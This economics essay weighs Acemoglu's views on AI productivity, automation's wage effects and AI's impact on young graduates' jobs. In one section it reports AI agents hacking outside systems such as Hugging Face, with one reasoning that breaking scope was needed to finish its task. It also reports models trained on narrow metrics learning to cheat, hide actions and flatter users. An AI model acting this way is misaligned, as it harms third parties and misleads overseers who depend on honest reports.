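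Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so it is hard to believe that a system unable to connect non-obvious ideas could have done it. That part of the June description is now out of date, at least for mathematics. The proof provides no evidence about whether AI can read a room, and the system did not work alone, since Alpöge contributed to the proof.

It also fits Acemoglu's theory fairly well, since proofs are easy to learn by his definition. In August he had praised AI's proofs to Lichtenberg but complained that the models needed "detailed babysitting".

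### Work that a computer cannot check

Automatic checking matters because companies train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A proof checker or a set of software tests can score millions of attempts. Scoring a redundancy plan or a diplomatic letter takes an experienced person, and another experienced person may disagree with the score.

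Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models had no external tools, but warns that there was too little earlier data on that test to detect one reliably. It also warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

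A common measure of progress has a similar limitation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, rates a model by the longest task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a professional. This length had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about three years. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. But these measurements cover software and AI research, and employers usually want work that is right more than half the time.

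How easily a task can be checked doesn't fully explain how well AI does it, though. Inference code is easy to test, since it either runs or doesn't, and engineers can time it. But OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of the inference tasks and did well at watching training runs, which seems to depend more on judgement. A model can in principle learn any task with a clear measure of success, but that doesn't mean it already has.

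There are also signs that AI models' ability carries over to work that only people can grade. In Merali's experiment, experienced professionals gave high marks to work the best models did on their own. This is probably the debate's best evidence against a sharp line between checkable and uncheckable work. Its weakness is that the tasks were short and came with instructions, while managers spend much of their day finding out what the task is.

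For ordinary professions, most of the large-scale figures measure what AI could do and how much people use it, not how good the results are. Murugan and colleagues compared 141 countries by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of working time that current AI could save. A 0.10 increase in exposure went with twelve times as much use of Claude per person of working age. The exposure ratings are therefore some evidence of where people find AI useful, but they don't show that anyone's work got better or cheaper. Murugan and colleagues also cite research that found large gaps between what AI could do in several occupations and what people use it for.

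The successes in mathematics and coding are therefore decent evidence that AI will improve at professional work with clear instructions and experts to judge it. They are much weaker evidence that it will improve at negotiating, managing people or deciding what a company should do next. But as the table's first row suggests, AI would not have to be good at those things to produce gains many times larger than Acemoglu forecasts.

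### Distorted intelligence

In September Acemoglu offered a new reason to doubt that AGI was near. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside systems, and some of the two companies' safety staff had resigned or called the race between laboratories irresponsible. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu (2026) argued that the laboratories may be training AI badly. Many people instead took the incidents as a sign that it was becoming too powerful to control.

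His main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents broke the rules to reach a goal. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its intended scope, but that the task was impossible otherwise and others were doing the same. Anthropic said its own incidents came from a similar recklessness in pursuing a task single-mindedly.

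Acemoglu traces this to reinforcement learning on narrow measures such as user satisfaction, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Models learn to raise the score however they can, which can include cheating, hiding what they did, flattering the user and sounding confident when wrong. He writes that social media companies also chased fast growth and a few metrics, and that the same mistake could do much more harm with more capable AI.

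Acemoglu also says that laboratories could build separate models or applications for programming, law and mathematics, but keep adjusting one large model to do all of them. He suspects that the model overfits each time, learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the general skill, and that each new layer of skills can distort the others. If he is right, the result is "a brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more as people demand more from it. The Norwegian version, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026) ("We have built an engine"), takes its title from his comparison of AI to a car. He sees a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work, while others see a supercar that wants to take the wheel from its driver.

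The incidents support Acemoglu's claim about bad incentives. An agent that continues an attack it knows is out of bounds is a good example of what training for completed tasks can produce. His house of cards claim, that adding new skills damages old ones, is much weaker. He admits that nobody can be sure of it, because the models are so complex and the companies reveal so little. If it were true, agents should have become less dependable as OpenAI trained them for more kinds of work, but their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Misbehaviour could still have increased, since the success rate doesn't measure how agents completed the tasks.

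Acemoglu repeated the argument on Twitter in October, and Gans replied that the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence is false. Agents that satisfy a badly specified goal in unauthorised ways are "super AND distorted", he wrote, and AI safety researchers have worried about them for years. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that pursues the absurd goal of making paperclips so effectively that it turns everything it can reach into them.

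Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence". Acemoglu wrote in the exchange that goal-driven behaviour is not intelligence, since plants and insects have it too, and that real intelligence is general, holistic and "well-adapted to its environment". By that definition, a system that hacks a website to pass a test is not very intelligent, however skilful the hack. Gans uses the word to mean the skill. The question that matters for productivity is whether bad goals limit what a system can do. Gans has the better argument on this, because distorted training does not stop a model from proving theorems or writing good code.

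Having to supervise a model makes it more expensive to use. Gans is optimistic about this because people already cope with one another's distortions. Companies do manage unreliable employees, but they spend a lot of money on contracts, audits and managers to do it. AI's economic effect may depend more on how much cheaper supervision can get as models improve than on whether anyone calls them superintelligent.

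They also disagree about how to limit the danger. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe domains, which Gans compares to the way laboratories handle pathogens they have created. Gans objects that this would have kept most people from ever using AI and left experiments to a privileged few. He would rather deal with harms as they appear. That approach is sensible for a chatbot that flatters its users, but less so for agents that break into other people's computers, because the damage may occur before anybody notices.

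Gans supports Acemoglu's argument when he points out that somebody always chooses the goals a model learns from, so its behaviour reflects the judgement of people at a few companies. Acemoglu had asked in the essay, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" Making AI reliably controllable would not resolve his concern, because the AI would then do whatever its owners wanted.

### Forecasts of AGI and the spread of applications

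The people who build AI mostly expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal, in *'It's Soon'* (2026), reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. In November his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

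These forecasts are about different things. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Almost no job requires that, so an AI could fail the test and still do most office work. Legg's version sets a lower bar. An automated researcher could transform AI development without being useful for other work, such as managing a hotel.

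Company leaders also have a financial stake in AGI, which is a reason to discount what they say. Some outsiders reject it entirely. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will program better versions of themselves as something futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. But he is writing about systems far beyond human ability, which very large economic gains would not require. His confidence about what language models cannot do also looks risky given the recent record.

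If Legg is right, Minimal AGI would arrive at least six years before the end of Acemoglu's decade. Acemoglu could reply that companies would still need time to adopt it, since applications have lagged well behind the models so far.

That reply is strong for today's AI but weaker for AGI. To use a model today, a business needs software that connects it to company records, and staff who know when to trust it. A system that could do whatever an office worker does could learn the job much as a new employee would, and set up much of the software itself. There are small signs of this at OpenAI, where several teams no longer hold office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work.

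Regulation, the need to earn customers' trust, the wait for physical equipment, and habit would still slow adoption. Fortune reports that even at OpenAI only a few people seem comfortable running many agents at once, and most use them sparingly and hesitantly. An accounting firm with thirty employees will probably take longer to adopt them.

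## How automation and new tasks affect wages

AI that falls well short of AGI can still change wages. The "displacement" that Acemoglu mentioned to Lichtenberg is a technical term from his work with Restrepo.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe three effects of technology on the demand for workers. Automation takes tasks away from people (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). New tasks give people other work (the reinstatement effect).

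For example, when software takes over an accountant's bookkeeping, the accountant loses that work. But cheaper bookkeeping may attract more clients who want advice, and the firm may start to sell a service no accountant offered before, such as a daily forecast of a client's cash flow.

### A worked example

Suppose people do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks, machines do the other 40, and each task always receives an equal share of national income. Workers then receive 60% of national income, which is called the labour share, and owners of capital receive the other 40%. If there are 100 workers and national income is $10 million, each worker earns $60,000.

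Firms now automate six of the workers' tasks. All 100 workers find jobs in the remaining 54 tasks, but those tasks bring in only 54% of national income. What happens to pay depends on how much national income grows:

average wage = labour share × national income ÷ number of workers

Under these assumptions, automating the six tasks multiplies national income by (old cost of the tasks ÷ new cost)^0.06. The table compares machines that do the tasks for a tenth of the old cost with machines that do them for three quarters of it.

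| Case | National income | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10.00 million | 60% | $60,000 |
| Machines cost a tenth as much as workers | $11.48 million | 54% | $62,000 |
| Machines cost three-quarters as much as workers | $10.17 million | 54% | $54,900 |
| Machines cost a tenth as much, and new tasks appear | $11.48 million | 60% | $68,900 |
| Machines cost three-quarters as much, and new tasks appear | $10.17 million | 60% | $61,000 |

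The very cheap machines raise wages by about 3%, while the mediocre ones lower them by more than 8%. Wages would stay the same if machines did the six tasks for about a sixth of the old cost. The labour share falls to 54% in both cases, and only new tasks raise it again.

The example leaves out new investment. If firms could keep buying machines at the same price, national income would grow until the average wage was higher than before, even with the mediocre machines. But the labour share would still be 54%, and the people who lost their old jobs could end up in worse ones even as the average wage rose.

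### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre case "so-so" automation. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, describe it as technology that displaces workers across many tasks while barely improving productivity. For example, a company will replace a worker who costs $40,000 with a machine that costs $39,000, even though it gains only $1,000 and the worker loses a $40,000 job.

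*AI and jobs*, a 2025 research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, gives self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of close substitutes. When a machine is a close substitute for a person, even a small improvement in the machine can cause a large shift away from people.

This complicates Acemoglu's remark, as paraphrased by Lichtenberg, that big companies should hope AI won't be that useful. His published estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain comes from a 14.4% saving on 4.6% of tasks. A 5% saving on 13% of tasks, or a 2% saving on a third of all tasks, would give about the same gain, but far more people would lose work.

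The reassuring number in Acemoglu's forecast is the 5% of tasks that AI would take over, not the 0.55% productivity gain. A company that fears unrest should hope that AI either takes over few tasks or does those tasks extremely well, because workers would fare worst if AI were just good enough to replace them.

### Robots and local wages

The best-known evidence that automation can lower wages is about industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work. Areas such as Detroit and Lansing were far more exposed to robots than others. One more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 0.42% and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points.

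If 60% of people have jobs, this works out to a little over three lost jobs per robot. Someone earning $60,000 would lose about $250 a year. MIT Sloan puts the national loss at about 400,000 jobs, which is only about a quarter of one percent of American jobs. The effects are larger, and painful, in the areas that installed the robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether the areas with many robots had already been in decline, which would make the comparison misleading, and found no difference in trends before 1990. They also found that the effect of robots was distinct from that of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other computer equipment. But estimating a national total from local losses requires further assumptions, since cheaper cars from Detroit also benefit buyers elsewhere.

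Other studies of robots have more positive findings. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. The economics blogger Noah Smith calls Acemoglu and Restrepo's result an outlier.

Acemoglu has a possible explanation for the disagreement. On Conversations with Tyler, he said that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, creating many new tasks that American companies did not create. If so, the same robot could hurt workers in the United States but not in Germany. This is plausible but would be more convincing with a measure of the new tasks in each country.

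### Work that did not exist in 1940

Acemoglu told Fortune that new tasks are "the real pathway to true human complementarity", rather than AI that helps people do their old work better or faster. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, doing old work faster can raise or lower pay, depending on which part of a job the technology takes over. If AI handles a lawyer's routine paperwork and clients want more expert advice, lawyers earn more. If AI lets people with little training give that advice, more people can compete for the work and pay falls.

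The most detailed history of new work is *New Frontiers* (2024), by the MIT economist David Autor and three co-authors. They collected new job titles from eight decades, linked them to US census records, and used patents to measure which occupations inventions had automated and which ones inventions had augmented. An invention augments an occupation when it complements what people in that occupation produce.

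They found that most people now work in specialties that appeared after 1940. The investment firm Apollo's chart *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024) gives the usual figure, but Acemoglu told Cowen it was 40% to 50%. The chart's word "occupations" slightly exaggerates the finding, because a specialty is narrower than an occupation. For example, a doctor in a branch of medicine that began in 1960 counts as doing new work, even though medicine is very old.

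Autor and colleagues found that inventions that augment an occupation lead to new work and raise demand for workers, while inventions that automate it reduce demand. They also found that the negative effect of automation has grown stronger over the past four decades, but the positive effect of augmentation has not. This supports Acemoglu's view that the balance between the two has worsened. He and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from industry data in 2019, but he admitted to Cowen that they lacked good measures of new tasks.

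The 60% figure also covers a very long period. Someone who loses a job at 50 cannot wait decades for new kinds of work to appear. Most economic models compare the economy before and after a new technology, as the worked example does, and leave out the unemployment and retraining in between.

The early evidence on AI shows both displacement and new work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that in online freelance markets, demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for AI-specific tasks rose. They found few studies of job creation and none that tried to predict new occupations systematically. A translator's lost commissions are much easier to count than jobs that don't have a name yet, so this research probably makes AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is.

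### Cowen's objection

In July, Cowen told Acemoglu that he strongly disagreed with the claim in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". Cowen thinks automation created that link. He said that the whole history since the Industrial Revolution supports his view and that American wages are very high. He also cited a new study of France by Barany, Patel and Siegel, which found no harm to the labour share up to 2019.

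Cowen said the US labour share had fallen only from 62% to 60%, if one counts the shares that companies give their employees. The official figures that Autor and Kausik use show a much larger fall, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. For a given level of output, workers earn about 3% less than at the old share by Cowen's figures, and about 14% less by the official ones.

Acemoglu replied that automation clearly lowers the labour share in the firms and industries that adopt it, but added, "That doesn't mean reduce the wage." He said wages grew quickly from the 1940s to the 1970s mainly because other technologies created new tasks for the people machines displaced.

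Cowen asked how often automation had lowered real wages overall in a rich country since the Second World War. Acemoglu did not name a case. He said national figures mix the effects of automation with those of everything else, and went back to the robot study. Cowen then said Acemoglu was using "a funny definition of automation", because machines and computers create so many of the new tasks, and Acemoglu agreed that they do.

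Cowen and Acemoglu disagree largely about whether to judge automation separately from the other effects of new technology. Cowen looks at the combined effect, which has made workers in rich countries far better off. Acemoglu separates automation from new tasks because nothing guarantees that future technology will bring the same mix of the two. Cowen's history is good evidence that automation and rising wages can go together for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence about AI if Autor and colleagues are right that the mix has been getting worse for workers since about 1980.

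Autor and Kausik offer Cowen some further support. They calculate that a 1% fall in the US labour share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by 2.4%, because output grows more than enough to offset the smaller share. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth from 1954 to 2019, and that more automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

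The principle is sound, and it matches the case of the very cheap machines in the table. The 2.4% figure is much less reliable. The formula behind it uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit of measurement. The same amount of capital has a positive logarithm when written as 200 dollars and a negative one when written as 0.2 thousand dollars. Counting capital in thousands of dollars, while keeping Autor and Kausik's other estimates, turns the wage gain into a loss. A real economic effect can't depend on the choice of unit. Autor and Kausik also assume a competitive economy, and acknowledge that wages would fall if the labour share fell because companies had gained market power.

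### The birth-rate paper

Cowen also asked about a new paper in which automation looks much more benign. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with economic growth from 1970, when those babies were entering the workforce, to 2020. One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with about 26% higher GDP per working-age adult. Total GDP was no lower, even though there were fewer workers.

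They found a similar pattern in 722 US commuting zones, where one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16% higher wages by 2020. They attribute this to companies developing and adopting more labour-saving technology when young workers are scarce. Places with lower birth rates also shifted towards high-tech industries, and countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in total factor productivity. Evidence from automation patents also supports this explanation, but it is weaker.

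Deaths in the Second World War provide another test. Most of the soldiers killed were young men, while the civilians killed were of all ages. Among 31 countries, those with more military deaths were richer per person by 1985, and those with more civilian deaths were, if anything, poorer. This fits the idea that a shortage of young workers matters more than a smaller population, but the sample is small.

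Smith accuses Acemoglu of contradicting himself by telling people not to worry about ageing because automation will make up for it, while also telling them to worry about automation because it does so little good. The paper's argument depends on automation raising wages, Smith says, but the robot study found that it lowers them, and Acemoglu warned in his 2021 paper *Harms of AI* that AI could push wages down without making workers more productive.

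The charge about wages is mostly mistaken. In the paper's model, automation lowers what an additional young worker is worth to an employer, just as in the robot study, and the gains go to owners of capital and to older, skilled workers. If a factory has 100 jobs but can find only 90 people, ten machines fill the gap without displacing anyone. If it already has 100 workers, the same ten machines put ten people out of work. The paper compares places with many young workers to places with few, rather than places that automated to otherwise identical places that did not, so it can't show that automation by itself raised anyone's pay.

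Smith has a better case about productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that one fewer birth per 100 people eventually shrinks the workforce by about 16%, which by itself would cut GDP by nearly 10%. To keep GDP from falling, technology and investment must make up that loss over about 30 years, or a little over 3% a decade. This is about six times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to TFP by 2034. Other technologies could supply the rest, so the two claims are compatible. But someone who expects so little from AI has less reason to be relaxed about a shrinking workforce.

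Some of Smith's scepticism about the statistics is also justified. When Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, urbanization and region together, the 26% gain across countries shrinks to about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result for American wages is more robust, at about 7% with all the controls. Smith suspects that it partly reflects talented people and high-tech companies moving to cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which happened to have low birth rates in 1940. A company can also patent a robot in one city, such as Boston, and use it in another, such as Gary, Indiana.

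Acemoglu had already answered the charge of inconsistency when Cowen raised it in July. He agreed that the paper was "a more positive vision", but said that it used the same task-based framework as his earlier work. When automation is a response to a shortage of workers, he said, it is very important for growth. He added that societies choose which technologies to develop and "could get that wrong". In 2010 he published a model in which scarce labour encourages innovation if the technology replaces workers and discourages it if the technology complements them.

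This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the same theory can explain both good and bad results from automation. The theory does make one useful prediction, that automation should do the most harm where the workers it replaces are plentiful. Falling birth rates protect young workers by making them scarce, but they would protect graduates much less if AI took over beginners' tasks faster than the number of beginners fell.

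## Whether young graduates are losing work to AI

Unemployment among new graduates in the United States is far below the 30% or 40% that Acemoglu warned about. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) gives the latest figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which show that 5.2% of people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree were unemployed in the third quarter of 2026.

Young graduates' unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. In June it was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Young graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than people their age without a degree, but that advantage has been shrinking since 2008. HR Dive reports that the Cleveland Fed estimates the gap at 2.5 percentage points, close to the smallest on record.

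### Unemployment and underemployment

Official statistics generally count people as unemployed only if they have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. A law graduate who gives up on law firms and takes a warehouse job therefore counts as employed. The New York Fed calls this graduate underemployed, because warehouse jobs do not typically require a degree.

The underemployment rate was 42.5% in the third quarter, close to Acemoglu's number. In October, Lichtenberg put it in a Fortune headline alongside street protests, in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need a degree*. But Acemoglu was talking about graduates who "can't find jobs", and underemployed graduates all have jobs. If he had meant jobs that need a degree, the United States would already have passed his threshold, and there has been no revolution.

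Underemployment was about this high in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed cautions that these jobs are not always badly paid or unskilled, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

The official unemployment rate misses some people who want work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. This group's unemployment rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). The rate is always highest in summer, by nearly two percentage points, because new graduates are looking for their first jobs. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching, which added almost two more percentage points.

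| Measure | Group | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | Graduates aged 22 to 27 | 5.2% |
| Unemployed in summer | Aged 22 to 25, bachelor's degree, not studying | 7.3% |
| Unemployed in summer, or wanting a job but not searching | Aged 22 to 25, bachelor's degree, not studying | About 9% |
| Acemoglu's hypothetical | New university graduates | 30% to 40% |
| In a job that typically needs no degree | Graduates aged 22 to 27 | 42.5% |

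### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is already hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu used for his productivity estimate.

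Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by 11%, while the number in the three least exposed groups rose by 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

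Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, because growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, so the 19% does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Employment at these firms as a whole rose by about 6%. The firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than firing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether it does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. In occupations where people mainly use AI as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This is what one would expect from Acemoglu's distinction between automation and new tasks.

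Brynjolfsson's explanation is that beginners mostly know what textbooks taught them, and language models have learned from the same textbooks. Experienced workers also know things that nobody wrote down. This is close to Acemoglu's idea of hard-to-learn tasks.

But adjusting for education makes the finding much weaker. In the sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the difference to 6 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

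Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling. Or the adjustment may hide part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what people learn in college. It's hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with a much smaller difference between the more and less exposed ones.

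The gap is also far smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2% in the ADP records but 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The ADP sample consists mostly of larger firms. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. They call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

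### Fewer openings without fewer jobs

Government payroll data offer some support for the claim that young graduates are losing work to AI. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found in *You're (not) Hired* that industries more exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers, a pattern that held across most sectors. The timing looked like an immediate effect of ChatGPT, though some of the trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

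An immediate effect is a little suspicious. Only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America, so very few could have replaced entry-level workers with it by then. Some firms may have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, but that would be an effect of expectations rather than automation.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. It also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

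Total employment is a poor guide to how hard it is to get a first job, because firms can hire fewer people without shrinking. Suppose a firm with 100 employees normally loses ten people a year and hires ten. If only seven leave and it hires seven, it still has 100 employees, but there are three fewer openings for graduates.

Statistics Canada was more reassuring in November, finding little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). If so, something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

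Fairlie and Wu found no clear effect on American graduates' unemployment either. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, above the 6.3% of summer 2022 but below the 7.8% of summer 2024. It had not risen significantly relative to either comparison group.

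This is compatible with the Stanford result. A graduate who takes a hotel reception job after failing to find work as a junior analyst reduces employment in the exposed occupations but isn't counted as unemployed. If total employment of young workers fell by 2%, their unemployment rate would rise by at most about two percentage points, even if everyone affected kept looking for work. A change that small is easy to miss in a survey with few recent graduates.

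In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues call AI's effects on the labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed". They report some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. That seems a fair summary of the American evidence.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and beginners are often the first people they stop hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, that the rate increases explain the Stanford pattern better than AI does.

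Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate barely moved. That test is weaker than it sounds, because their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall, whereas the effect of a temporary shock should have faded.

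Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, but this doesn't fully explain the Stanford result, which is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic boom, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17, which came after late 2022, need another explanation.

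Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely see in person, so companies that work remotely may prefer experienced people. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests to him that remote work is the cause.

A New York Fed study supports Acemoglu. CBS News reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% in the four years from 2022. The Daily Upside says remote work explains 64% of the rise, which is about 0.4 percentage points. The study stops before 2026, so it can't rule out a larger role for AI since then.

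Adjusting for remote work reduces the Stanford estimate only slightly, from 18 points to 15. The economists Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, found that the same adjustment weakened the link with AI much more. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence connecting unemployment in 2026 to remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI can help with many of the jobs people can do from home.

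In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, instead blames a low rate of hiring across all industries, with workers holding on to the jobs they have. The information sector, where one might expect AI to do the most damage, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. EPI adds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly, and that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees.

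A general hiring slump hurts anyone looking for a first job, but it explains less well why young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen so far behind young people in other occupations. One possible reason is that people tend to enter exposed jobs after college, at 22 or later, so more of them are still looking for a first job when hiring freezes. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

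### How researchers measure exposure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives to their main exposure rating and got similar results. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* also used five measures but found no clear signs of disruption. The difference between the two studies' findings probably has more to do with the employment data and the period than with the choice of exposure rating.

Studying firms instead of occupations should help because it shows who has adopted AI, but the results conflict. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. According to AI World, they found that junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing.

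The payments company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs measured AI adoption at more than 21,000 firms by how much they spent on it. At the firms that spent the most, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum told NPR that this is the opposite of what one would see if AI were replacing entry-level workers.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. A fast-growing company has money for AI subscriptions and needs more staff anyway, so the 12% may reflect its growth more than its use of AI. A company that advertises for AI specialists may be reorganizing in ways that would have reduced junior hiring even without AI.

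AI has probably closed off some entry-level jobs, particularly where firms use it to do a task outright. The 19% figure probably overstates the national effect by a lot, because the gap is much smaller in the government survey and after adjusting for education.

### The class of 2026

Lichtenberg wrote only of "grumbling" at the spring ceremonies, but at two of them students booed the speakers, Gloria Caulfield and Eric Schmidt, when they praised AI. The booing is better evidence of resentment and fear than of joblessness, because most of those students had not yet spent a summer looking for full-time work, and about 94% of recent graduates in the labour force had jobs at the time.

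Some of the fear comes from graduates' own job searches. Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May, told NPR that she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without an offer. In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. But applicants rarely learn why a company rejected them, so the survey can't establish how often AI was the reason.

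Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu's data for that summer do not show this, since the rate was higher two summers earlier. But their group includes several years of graduates. If the newest class makes up a quarter of the group, an extra four percentage points of unemployment in that class would raise the overall rate by only one point.

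### What a move towards 30% would look like

By a rough calculation, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI would have to fall by about 46% for unemployment among young graduates to rise from 5% to 30%. That rise would mean 25 fewer jobs for every 100 graduates who want to work. The calculation assumes that about 57% of employed graduates are in the two most exposed groups of occupations, the same share as among young workers in the Stanford sample in 2022, and that employment in other occupations doesn't change.

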